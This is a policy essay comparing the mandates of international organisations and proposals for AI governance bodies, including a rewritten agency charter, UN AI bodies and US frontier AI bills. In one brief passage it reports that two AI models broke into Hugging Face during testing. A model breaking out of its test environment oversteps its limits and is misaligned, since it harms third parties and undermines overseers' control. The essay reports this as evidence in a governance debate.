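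The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a similar clause in its dispute rules, under which rulings "cannot add to or diminish the rights and obligations" in its agreements. The United States complained that the WTO's highest tribunal, the Appellate Body, had violated this clause, for example by restricting how governments calculate duties on unfairly cheap imports. But the Appellate Body itself made the final decision on what the agreements meant, and the clause did not settle the dispute. From 2017 the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, and by December 2019 too few were left to hear any appeals.

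### The vote to identify users of chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) originally investigated whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but not who had. From 2015, a separate team created by the UN Security Council identified the attackers. Its mandate needed renewal every year. In November 2017, after the team had blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack, Russia vetoed the renewal and the team closed.

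Britain then proposed giving the task to the OPCW's own staff. On June 27, 2018, the members voted 82 to 24 in favour, exceeding the required two-thirds majority of 71 votes.

Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame and that the OPCW would need a treaty amendment to do so. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one vote against such an amendment defeats it, so Russia could have blocked it alone. Supporters answered that members have the power to ensure compliance. They could also point out that the Convention already requires inspectors to report information that might identify a weapon's origin.

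The supporters seem to have had the better legal argument, since a ban on using chemical weapons is hard to enforce without knowing who used them. But no court ruled on the question. Members could have asked the UN General Assembly to let them seek an opinion from the International Court of Justice, but did not.

Opponents had another chance to stop the work in November 2018, when members voted on the budget that would pay for it. The budget passed by 99 votes to 27. In April 2020 the new investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017, and a year later members suspended Syria's right to vote.

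This looks more like adaptation that most members chose than agency slack. It suggests that a strict amendment rule protects a minority only if the majority cannot call a new power a way of carrying out the existing treaty.

### Closed lists, expiry dates and budgets

The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a closed list of the chemicals that countries must declare and open to inspection. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the list. In November 2019 members agreed to add Novichoks, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. It was the first change to the list since the Convention took effect in 1997.

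The delay did less harm than it might have because the Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. The list did limit what inspectors could routinely check.

An illustrative list doesn't provide this protection. In the talks on the WHO's annex, a draft defined a "pathogen with pandemic potential" as any pathogen that could spread steadily among people and cause a pandemic emergency. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, reports that negotiators were still discussing the definition in September, including a possible "non-exhaustive list". Officials could use such a list as a guide, but the rules could still cover pathogens that weren't on it.

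Expiry dates have had mixed results too. Russia's veto ended the UN investigation in Syria, but seven months later the OPCW took over the task with no expiry date. The Financial Action Task Force's temporary mandate also later became open-ended. An expiry date can end limits that many people wanted to keep. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed one extension of up to five years and expired in February 2026.

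Finke reviewed a group of earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its goal. Finke recommends a fixed five-year term for a treaty capping AI training, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

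The advantage of a fixed term is that nobody can dispute when it ends. But the end date does not depend on whether AI has become safe, and developers who expected the treaty to lapse could spend the five years preparing a much larger training run. Finke's plan could also widen the organization's mandate, because its conditions would have to cover "catastrophic societal developments" as well as misuse and loss of control. For example, Finke suggests that governments might have to submit plans for dealing with rapid job losses. The staff who assessed those plans would be judging labour policy to decide when a safety treaty could end.

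Budget limits have not reliably prevented expansion. The IMF took on most of its new subjects between 2003 and 2023, when its budget hardly grew in real terms. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that the Fund paid for them by reallocating money, making savings and relying on staff overtime. The budget limit did force the IMF to scale down some strategies after publishing them, and it seems to have made the work on new subjects less thorough.

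### Ratification, courts and withdrawal

Requiring a charter amendment has stopped at least one large expansion of the IMF's powers. In September 1997, governments planned to amend the charter so that the IMF could require members to let money move freely across their borders. An amendment needs the approval of three-fifths of the members, together holding 85 per cent of the votes. The Asian financial crisis, which was already spreading, turned many governments against the idea, and they dropped it. If the board could have adopted the power by a simple majority that September, the IMF might have been enforcing it during the crisis. IMF staff could still advise countries to open their markets, because giving advice required no amendment.

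Ratification can also delay changes that nearly everyone has accepted. In December 2023 IMF members approved a 50 per cent increase in quotas, the money they commit to the Fund. The increase cannot take effect without American consent, and the United States had not ratified it as of April 2026, as Bretton Woods Project (2026) noted. In October Bessent was still seeking approval from Congress.

Court review worked for Germany when it challenged the European Union's ban on tobacco advertising, and courts can sometimes help even when the organization has no court of its own. In 2001 the UN Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of al-Qaeda and froze his assets without letting him see the evidence. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the European law that applied the freeze to him. The next year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests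 for removal from the list. The case led to a fairer procedure but did not reduce the Council's powers. A developer might similarly persuade a national court not to enforce an AI agency's order.

A member can put pressure on an organization by withdrawing, but only if it is important enough. The United States announced in 1975 that it would leave the International Labour Organization (ILO), citing the organization's "increasing politicization" among other complaints. It left in 1977, and the ILO lost about a quarter of its budget. The United States returned in 1980, after President Carter concluded that the remaining members had dealt with many of the complaints.

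The example charter contains no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members usually cannot leave such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies a right to leave. A government that wanted to leave might therefore have to break the treaty.

### The example charter rewritten

A narrower version of the example charter, based on these cases, could replace "all measures necessary" with the following.

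> 1. The Agency shall help members reduce the risk that frontier AI causes an event listed in the Annex.
> 2. Frontier AI means any model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used for the largest model.
> 3. The Agency may test frontier models, inspect declared data centres, and suspend the training or release of a frontier model for up to 30 days. It has no other powers over members, developers or users.
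> 4. The Agency shall not decide what people or models may say, or who receives computing power, even if this could affect the risk of a listed event.
> 5. Members may give the Agency new powers or permanently add events to the Annex only by an amendment, which binds only members that ratify it. They may add an event once, for 12 months, by a three-quarters vote.
> 6. Any member, and any developer under an order, may ask an independent court whether the Agency has exceeded its powers.
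> 7. The Agency shall not accept money reserved for a particular task.
> 8. The Agency's powers end after five years unless two-thirds of members vote to renew them.
> 9. A member may leave on one year's notice.

The Annex would list the use of a weapon capable of mass killing, an attack that shuts down essential services, and the loss of human control over an AI model.

| Paragraph | What it would block | Cost in slower response |
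|---|---|---|
| 1. Listed events | Stretching "catastrophic harm" to cover elections or employment | The agency must wait for a vote before acting on a new kind of danger |
| 2. Moving threshold | Rules reaching ordinary software as training gets cheaper | The agency cannot act against a small model with a dangerous skill |
| 3. Listed powers | Implied powers, such as licences for chip sales | The agency cannot shut down a model already in use |
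| 4. Forbidden acts | Control of speech, and economic tasks added in bargaining | The agency cannot order a filter against virus instructions, so it must suspend the whole model or ask governments to act |
| 5. Amendment | New powers by ordinary vote, and emergency definitions that become permanent | Permanent changes may take years |
| 6. Court | The agency's lawyers having the last word on its powers | A lawsuit could hold up an urgent order |
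| 7. Funding | Donors who pay for new tasks | A worried government cannot quickly pay for extra tests |
| 8. Expiry | Renewal by silence | Powers could lapse during a crisis, and developers could wait for the date |
| 9. Withdrawal | Members trapped in an agency they no longer support | A member needs a year to free itself if a country outside the treaty races ahead |

Paragraph 4 forbids acts instead of subjects because of the World Bank's experience. If the charter banned "political matters", officials could reclassify persuasion as a safety matter, as the Bank reclassified corruption as an economic one. They would find it harder to deny that an order to change a chatbot's answers decides what a model may say. The paragraph's last words also rule out the argument that a forbidden act is allowed because it would make people safer.

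Paragraph 5 would not have settled the OPCW dispute by itself, because members would still have argued about whether identifying attackers was a new power, so paragraph 6 lets any member go to court without the majority's permission. The agency could still publish studies of political persuasion if its staff linked them to a listed event, and governments might follow its advice.

The one-year notice period in paragraph 9 is a compromise between the four months Finke recommends and the two years the ILO required. Finke bases four months on how fast companies have built the largest data centres, so that members could respond if an outside state began to catch up. The ILO's two years gave its other members time to address American complaints before the United States left. During the one-year period, a member could still refuse to ratify any amendment it disliked.

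Suppose thousands of copies of a frontier model trade shares for banks, all sell on the same morning, and stock markets in ten countries have to close. Nobody has used a weapon or attacked anything, and the banks can still switch the model off. Under the original charter, the agency could call this a catastrophe and issue orders the same day. Under the new charter, the agency would have no authority until three-quarters of the members voted to add market collapses to the Annex, which might take several weeks. Financial regulators would have to act in the meantime.

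The temporary entry would then lapse after 12 months. If ratifying a permanent one took as long as the IMF's quota increase, the agency would lose its authority over market collapses for more than a year. Founders could avoid this gap by letting temporary entries last three years, but by then the agency would probably have a finance department whose staff would want to keep it.

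## What the United Nations' AI bodies are mandated to do

The United Nations has a panel of 40 experts who report on AI and a yearly forum where governments discuss it. The mandates of both cover almost any civilian use of AI, but neither body can order a government or a company to do anything. The UN has no AI agency with powers like those in the rewritten charter.

### From an advisory group to a resolution

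In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres formed a High-level Advisory Body on AI to analyse the international governance of AI and make recommendations. In an interim report that December, the UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body (2023) interpreted its mandate broadly, "not merely as considering how to govern AI today" but also as preparing institutions for faster change. The report covered deepfakes, job losses, threatened languages and climate change.

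*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, made seven recommendations, including a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a global fund and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. One of its main arguments was that many countries lacked representation, since 118 had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and only seven had joined all of them. It added that a policy dialogue "does not mean global governance of all aspects of AI". The advisory body considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one yet, though it thought governments might need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious.

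Also in September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy that ranges from internet access to online safety. In it they decided to create the panel and the dialogue but left the details for later. The General Assembly settled those details in August 2025 and gave both bodies less to do than the advisers had proposed.

| | Advisers' proposal, 2024 | Resolution, 2025 |
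|---|---|---|
| Panel's reports | A yearly report, quarterly digests, and special reports on new risks or gaps in governance | One yearly summary report, with thematic briefs when the Panel thinks them necessary |
| Dialogue's meetings | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
| Serious AI incidents | Governments would share them voluntarily at the dialogue | Not mentioned |

The Secretary-General convened a temporary group that led to two standing bodies in less than two years. UNESCO's move into bioethics also began when its secretariat chose the subject and gathered the experts. But at the UN, governments cut back the experts' plan before approving it.

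### The limit to civilian AI

The UN General Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), limits the activities of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to "the non-military domain". Negotiators tightened this wording over several drafts. One June draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), mentions the non-military domain only to describe the Compact. In the June 24 draft, the resolution "focuses on" non-military AI, and in the July 17 draft, the resolution and the activities of both bodies "are limited to" it. The stricter wording would make it hard for an official to defend a study of military drones as a side topic, as they could have under "focuses on".

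The limit appears in the preamble, which usually gives background rather than instructions, but the Panel has followed it. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) leaves out autonomous weapons and other military AI. It also leaves out military misuse of chemical and biological technology, though it discusses misuse by non-state groups. Although the Panel's mandate is very broad, it excludes some of the most catastrophic risks, such as an army laboratory using a chatbot to make a pathogen.

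### Reports that may not prescribe policy

The Panel's yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the Panel may report that current safety tests miss dangerous behaviour, but should not tell governments to ban untested models. The resolution also restricts the Panel to "synthesizing and analysing existing research", so it has no authority to test a model or demand a developer's records, and depends on what companies, universities and safety institutes choose to publish.

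The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 Panel members, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. More than 2,600 people applied for the first Panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. UN staff support the Panel but do not direct its scientific work or approve its findings. This gives Guterres less control than UNESCO's head had over the bioethics committee, although he did choose the 40 names the Assembly voted on.

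The General Assembly provided no new money. It told the Secretary-General to find staff "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute. Donors must make their contributions public, but the resolution does not stop them from reserving money for particular subjects.

The Dialogue is "a platform to discuss international cooperation". Its seven subjects include safe AI systems, computing capacity in developing countries, human rights, open-source models, and AI's "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications". The list seems to cover nearly every subject outside military AI. The Dialogue's only regular product is a summary by its two co-chairs.

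### What the Panel published in 2026

In March the Panel elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Its preliminary report, released on July 1, covers subjects from self-driving chemistry laboratories to AI toys. It also describes machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". These subjects all fall within the Panel's mandate to assess AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts".

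The rule against prescribing policy was harder to follow. In the chapter on governance, the Panel called platforms for dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "critical" and described a UN-based platform as "one promising option". This seems at most a small step beyond the rule, because the Panel presented the platform as an option alongside AI summits and standards bodies. A strict reader could still call it a recommendation that favours the organization that created the Panel.

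The Panel will find it harder to avoid giving policy advice in a planned brief on how well different kinds of AI governance work. If the Panel finds that binding laws reduce harm and voluntary pledges do not, governments will know which to choose without explicit advice. The Panel also plans briefs on subjects such as space, courts and financial markets. It can choose these subjects itself, so it can widen its work without a vote, but it has said it would wait for member states to set new tasks.

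The co-chairs were much blunter in a separate message, writing that AI was becoming "a weapon and a tool of domination" and that most nations' sovereignty was at stake (quoted in Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*). Ressa also told UN News (2026) that the UN was the body that could act, and asked whether its members would. In its press release, the United Nations (2026) called the message personal, so the message did not break the rule on reports. But the UN put it on the same web page as the report, where readers could easily take it for the Panel's own view.

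### Two days in Geneva

The first full Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Guterres said 111 of the countries attending had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, allAfrica reported.

At the opening, Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge for companies, according to Greater Belize Media's *UN Chief Sounds Alarm as AI Outpaces Global Safeguards*. He also urged large AI companies to disclose their full environmental footprint and to run all data centres on renewable energy by 2030, as L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026) reported. The resolution allows participants to discuss both subjects but gives the Dialogue no power to impose either demand, so the meeting seems to have stayed within its mandate.

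When Secretary-General Guterres launched the Dialogue in September 2025, he called it "the world's principal venue for collective focus on this transformative technology" (*Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*). This went further than the General Assembly's resolution, which had not given the Dialogue priority over other forums. His description could still become true if governments began to take their AI disputes there first.

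### Guterres's two speeches in November 2026

At the Bridgetown summit on November 23, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight". The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not do all this alone. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue currently has the power to evaluate a model.

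The next day he told the Security Council that governments should use both bodies to build cooperation, including common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to verify its risks. According to Xinhua, he then described three dangers:

- **Weapons:** armed forces use AI to select targets and might connect it to the systems that control nuclear weapons.
- **Falsehoods:** AI-made lies make it harder for opponents to agree on peace.
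- **An uncontrolled race:** competition between companies and countries increases demand for energy, water and minerals, which is already causing tension.

The Panel and the Dialogue could address falsehoods and the civilian side of the AI race, but not weapons. Governments could discuss baselines at the Dialogue, but would need a separate agreement to make them binding.

The Secretary-General can bring a threat to peace before the Security Council and propose a response, but only member states can give a UN body new powers. Guterres's speech therefore left the Panel's powers unchanged between November 22 and November 25. He leaves office at the end of December, so he will not be there to pursue his proposal. In late November governments had not yet chosen his successor.

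A speech can still influence what governments negotiate next. His one-year deadline falls in November 2027, during the General Assembly session in which members will review the Compact. At that review they may decide whether the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue should continue. This gives them a chance to stop or change both bodies, which most UN mandates lack. However, the word "may" makes the decision optional, and nothing in the resolution ends the terms if members do not act.

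The Security Council, unlike the Secretary-General, can bind every member state. In 2004 it required all governments to outlaw helping non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could in theory pass a similar resolution on dangerous AI models, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, could veto it. So far the Council has mostly debated the subject. Its informal expert group on technology first met on November 18, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). In Geneva that month, about 100 countries failed to open negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

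### The positions of the United States, China and developing countries

The General Assembly created the Panel without a vote in August 2025. The next month, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. When the Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote, as Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against it.

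The American delegation called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. This is a weak legal argument, because the UN Charter lets the Assembly discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and create subsidiary bodies, and a panel that summarizes research takes no power from any state. The objection makes more sense as a worry that governments might later expand the Panel's work. In September 2026 President Trump chose a voluntary approach at home and hosted American technology executives who agreed to a code of conduct on AI safety, according to The Express Tribune.

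China supports a larger role for the UN. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it backed UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. It also opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or spread disinformation, so the institution it had in mind might well deal with speech. But the initiative also stresses respect for national sovereignty, which suggests China would be wary of foreign inspectors. China voted for the Panel's members in February, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Guterres praised the Chinese initiative at a conference in Shanghai in July (*Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, 2026).

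Many developing countries want the UN involved because other forums have left them out. During the February debate, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. According to the United Nations record, it called for "comprehensive international frameworks" that would guarantee those countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. Uruguay also regretted that anyone had called for a vote. Paraguay and Tunisia, both members of the bloc, abstained.

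Some leaders want firmer rules as well as a say in AI governance. At the Bridgetown summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that a frontier AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also argued that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could limit the concentration of power. Participants also proposed shared computing power. But a government can support all of this without accepting an international body that gives it orders.

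### Broad subjects and few powers

The breadth of these mandates is a poor guide to their coercive power, as the table shows.

| Body or agreement | Subjects | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory Body, 2023–2024 | International governance of AI | Gave advice, then disbanded |
| Global Digital Compact | Digital policy, including AI, outside the military | Sets non-binding commitments |
| Scientific Panel | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Summarizes existing research |
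| Global Dialogue | Non-military AI, from safety to culture and open-source software | Holds discussions and issues a co-chairs' summary |
| Secretary-General | Any UN subject, including military AI | Makes proposals and recommends the Panel's members |
| Security Council | Threats to international peace and security | Can bind all members, subject to five vetoes |

The Panel may write about election falsehoods, children's chatbots and the effects of AI on employment, but it cannot require a developer even to answer a letter. Its range of subjects alone could give the mistaken impression that the UN already has the broad AI mandate that opponents of an agency fear. The example charter, by contrast, covers one subject but grants almost unlimited powers.

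The risk of expansion at the UN therefore comes mainly from new powers over subjects that the mandates already cover. Suppose governments responded to Guterres in 2027 by letting the Panel evaluate frontier models before release, without changing its list of subjects. The Panel could then test a model for help with pathogens, but also for its effects on voters, jobs and minority languages, without anyone having to reinterpret the mandate. Governments could prevent this by limiting the testing power to a short list of dangers and keeping the broader list for reports and discussion.

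## Narrow catastrophic-risk agencies compared with comprehensive AI bodies

Governments that want an AI agency with real powers could give it one task, as the example charter does, or make it part of an organization that deals with AI in general. An agency with one task may still need control over software connections, chips or research, although supporters of this approach often present it as a protection against overreach.

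### Five proposals

Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* describes a body whose only task would be to prevent AI catastrophes. It would not cover privacy, bias or market regulation because governments disagree about them too much. Its main power would come from a registry of application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which other software uses a model. If a company broke the rules, the organization could remove it from the registry or revoke its access keys.

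Bayer suggests that even this mandate could later expand to include branches for ethics, human rights or data governance. *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025), which sets out an earlier version of the plan, says that the plan's scope "can gradually expand over time". The added protocols would be optional, and states would keep a veto over the basic standards.

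*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Canadian research centre CIGI, starts with a much wider aim, "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI for all humanity. It lists nine possible protocols, on subjects from access to AI tools to the possible emergence of sentient AI. States would sign each protocol separately. An early safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers.

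| Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions |
| Manageable | Computing providers, developers and users need licences |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until safety methods improve |

An accounting firm would need a licence if its assistant ran on a model in the "manageable" tier. A council would set the boundaries between tiers, and a scientific commission would assess the risks. Where scientists disagreed, regulators would use the most cautious estimates. Suppose estimates of a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe ranged from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, and the council allowed anything below 1 in 10,000, a typical limit for severe core damage in nuclear plants. The model would fail because the highest estimate was above the limit. A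 single new study could therefore bring many users under the rules without any change to the treaty.

Ho and colleagues divide the work among four bodies. A commission would build scientific consensus, a governance organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a "collaborative" would spread access to AI, and a research project would work on safety. This separates inspection from the distribution of technology, but the bodies could still jointly pressure states. Ho and colleagues suggest that the collaborative could offer its technology only to countries that accept the safety rules. States might also refuse AI imports from countries that the governance organization had not certified.

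*Global AI Governance and the United Nations* (Nabil, 2023) opposes a new general agency for AI. Nabil, who works at a taxpayers' think tank in Washington, would have existing UN bodies handle AI within their own fields, mostly through voluntary principles. Norway and Finland's call to explore an institution for frontier AI, the most prominent proposal of 2026, leaves most of the design open.

| Proposal | Subjects | Strongest power | Who could widen the mandate |
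|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe-only organization | AI capable of massive harm | Revoking API access | The organization, through new branches and optional protocols |
| Framework convention | Almost any global AI issue | Licensing and banning AI systems | States that sign new protocols, and the council, which decides on amendments to the safety protocol |
| Four institutions | Benefits and risks of advanced AI | Monitoring, and possibly control of inputs such as chips | Not specified |
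| Norwegian and Finnish call | Frontier AI | Enabling verification | Not specified |
| Existing UN bodies | AI in each body's own field | No new binding powers | The members of each body |

### Does a narrow aim limit an agency?

The proposals give little support to the premise that an agency covering fewer subjects has less power, which is the first premise of the case for a narrow agency. In the framework convention, nearly all the coercive powers belong to the safety protocol, which has one of the narrowest aims. The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence also has a single aim, and it would restrict chips, training and research.

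This pattern arises because an agency that has to prevent every engineered pandemic fails if it misses one laboratory, so it has grounds to watch everyone who could build or use a dangerous model. A body that advises on employment can give bad advice in one country without causing a disaster elsewhere. For example, Bayer acknowledges that developers could get around Bayer's registry with unregistered APIs, copied APIs or private systems. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer also needs no key. To close these gaps, the organization would have to ask for power over downloads or computers.

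Supporters of a narrow agency also expect governments to agree on it more easily. Bayer thinks rival governments might cooperate against an AI that nobody controls, just as they would against an alien invasion. Nabil replies that governments broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is harmful, whereas experts still dispute the long-run dangers of AI. The agency's members could therefore argue over which catastrophe to prevent. UN negotiators have struggled to agree even on autonomous weapons, a much better-defined subject.

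The strictness of a treaty's rules may affect whether governments join more than the number of subjects it covers. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes a trade-off between wide membership and demanding commitments. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement settled for pledges with few legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. A government might likewise sign a narrow AI treaty that required yearly reports but reject an equally narrow one that let inspectors into its data centres.

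Bayer would also keep references to human rights out of the founding agreement, because not every state accepts them. Leaving them out could well bring in more members, but it would remove words that a court might use to limit the agency. A person whose access the agency cut off would then have to rely on national law or other treaties.

A narrow agency's success would be hard to measure because the disasters it aims to prevent are rare, even though measurability is another supposed advantage of a narrow aim. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 per cent a year without the agency and 0.5 per cent with it. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years is then about 90 per cent without the agency and 95 per cent with it. Someone who initially thought it 50 per cent likely that the agency worked should be only about 51 per cent confident after ten quiet years. The agency could therefore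 claim success after any quiet decade, while its critics could say it had never been necessary.

A narrow mandate makes it easier to see when an agency goes beyond it. A study of voters would stand out in the budget of an agency that otherwise tested whether AI models could help people create pathogens, but it would be one project among many at a general AI agency.

### Would a broad body do better?

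Supporters of a broad body can point out that solving one problem may worsen another. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-damaging chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took nearly three decades to amend the treaty to limit them. An AI agency responsible only for catastrophic risks might similarly ban open-weight models and leave a few companies in control of the technology. The framework convention lists this concentration of power as a possible subject for a separate protocol.

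Yet the ozone treaty's members eventually fixed their mistake without merging the treaty with the climate treaties. A narrow AI agency could have a duty to consult competition and human rights bodies before issuing a rule. This might work less well than having one organization weigh every effect, but no single organization would need every power.

A single body could also close gaps between institutions. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) expect several overlapping institutions and warn that these may duplicate work, leave some problems unaddressed and let governments choose whichever forum suits them. They still prefer this arrangement, partly because different problems need different members. Military talks, for example, may work only among a few states, while access to AI concerns all of them.

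The World Trade Organization illustrates both a benefit and a risk of central authority. Cihon and colleagues credit it with making common trade rules effective. They also describe a "chilling effect", in which negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with its rules. A comprehensive AI body with that much influence could discourage national laws on AI and employment, for example, even without ruling on them.

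Poorer states may gain the most from a single forum. A foreign ministry with two technology specialists cannot send them to seven sets of meetings, and Cihon and colleagues find that fragmented systems raise the cost of taking part. But a single forum also gives lobbyists one target, while having many forums favors large states and companies, which can afford to send people to all of them. A vote in a single body would also give poorer states little influence if the United States and China made their important decisions elsewhere.

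Nabil's main objection is that a broad agency would be divided and ineffective. Autonomous weapons, facial recognition and economic development raise different questions, and governments with opposed political values would have to settle all of them in one place. This seems right about a single agency with no specific mandate, but the objection is weaker against the framework convention, because a state could sign the safety protocol and reject the other protocols. Nabil's objection also implies that a broad agency might be too weak to threaten anyone's liberty.

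Nabil's alternative of relying on existing UN bodies also has a gap, because those bodies do not test frontier models. He doubts that AI needs an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, because AI's inputs are mainly digital and the barriers to entry are low. That argument fits copying a model better than training a frontier one, which takes so many chips that inspectors could find them.

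Cihon and colleagues treat breadth and centralization as separate, since a central body could cover only a few related subjects, such as high-risk military uses. They worry that any central body may be slow to create and hard to change. In 1947, 19 countries negotiated a 26 per cent tariff cut in eight months. The trade round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to agree a 38 per cent cut. They conclude that a well-designed central body could help, but that locking in a bad design might be worse than fragmentation.

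The framework convention could lock in such a design. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that the institutions created for the safety protocol could also serve the other protocols. Officials who license AI users for safety could then also administer a protocol on AI persuasion. States would have consented to each protocol separately but might have thought less about what the same officials could do with all of them.

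### Critics who fear safety rules more than the lack of an agency

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes giving strong powers to either kind of agency. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argues that controlling dangerous AI everywhere would require worldwide surveillance and a concentration of political power that could itself be catastrophic. He also doubts that rival states would obey. He prefers existing law, professional standards and continuing international discussion.

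In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, compares a general-purpose model to a computer, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. He argues that requiring developers to prove a model safe before release would therefore limit who may have it. Governments and large companies would keep full access, while everyone else would use a restricted product. Howard would regulate harmful uses and leave development open, so that more people could study models and build defences.

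The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. They oppose limiting powerful models to a few trusted organizations because they think this concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They want governments to build resilience instead, for example by strengthening cyber defences and checks on orders for dangerous biological materials. They also support some regulation, such as incident reporting.

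In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. The incident weakens part of this argument, because it shows that a model can cause harm before deployment. However, nobody died, and isolating tests better is the kind of ordinary control that Narayanan and Kapoor would support.

Supporters of regulation reply that without an agency, companies or presidents make the decisions. In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a coalition of advocacy groups urged the Senate to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards (ARI 2026). Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes the American system as "ad hoc governance", in which the White House controls releases through executive orders and export controls.

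Events in the summer of 2026 are good evidence for that description. On June 12 the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Four lawmakers then had to ask what legal authority and criteria the department had used, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office. OpenAI later limited the launch of new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI got approval for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 in July. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Sen. Gillibrand's office, shows that senators were still asking in August which agencies and officials made such decisions.

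This is strong evidence that control can exist without an agency. It also supports Howard's warning, because officials and a company had decided who could use a powerful model while the public waited. A statute could make the criteria public and allow appeals, but it could also make a temporary practice permanent. Cass-Beggs and colleagues add that unprepared governments are more likely to adopt badly considered measures in a crisis. The FATF's rule on charities, written within weeks of September 11, is an example.

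### Who would decide under the American bills

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. All three cover fairly narrow subjects, so they differ mostly in the powers they give. The table adds a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

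| Bill | Who tests the model | Who can stop it | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | The release seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The government, by withholding approval | The model lacks the approval it needs before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | The government | The model is dangerous, though there are no binding federal safety standards |
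| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators, whom developers may pay | The government | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one of three causes |

Under the MONITOR Act, a company would have to wait for officials to act before releasing a new model. If a government shutdown closed the regulator for a month, the release would be delayed unless the law set a deadline for a decision. Under a law that only lets officials block models, the company could release the model during the shutdown.

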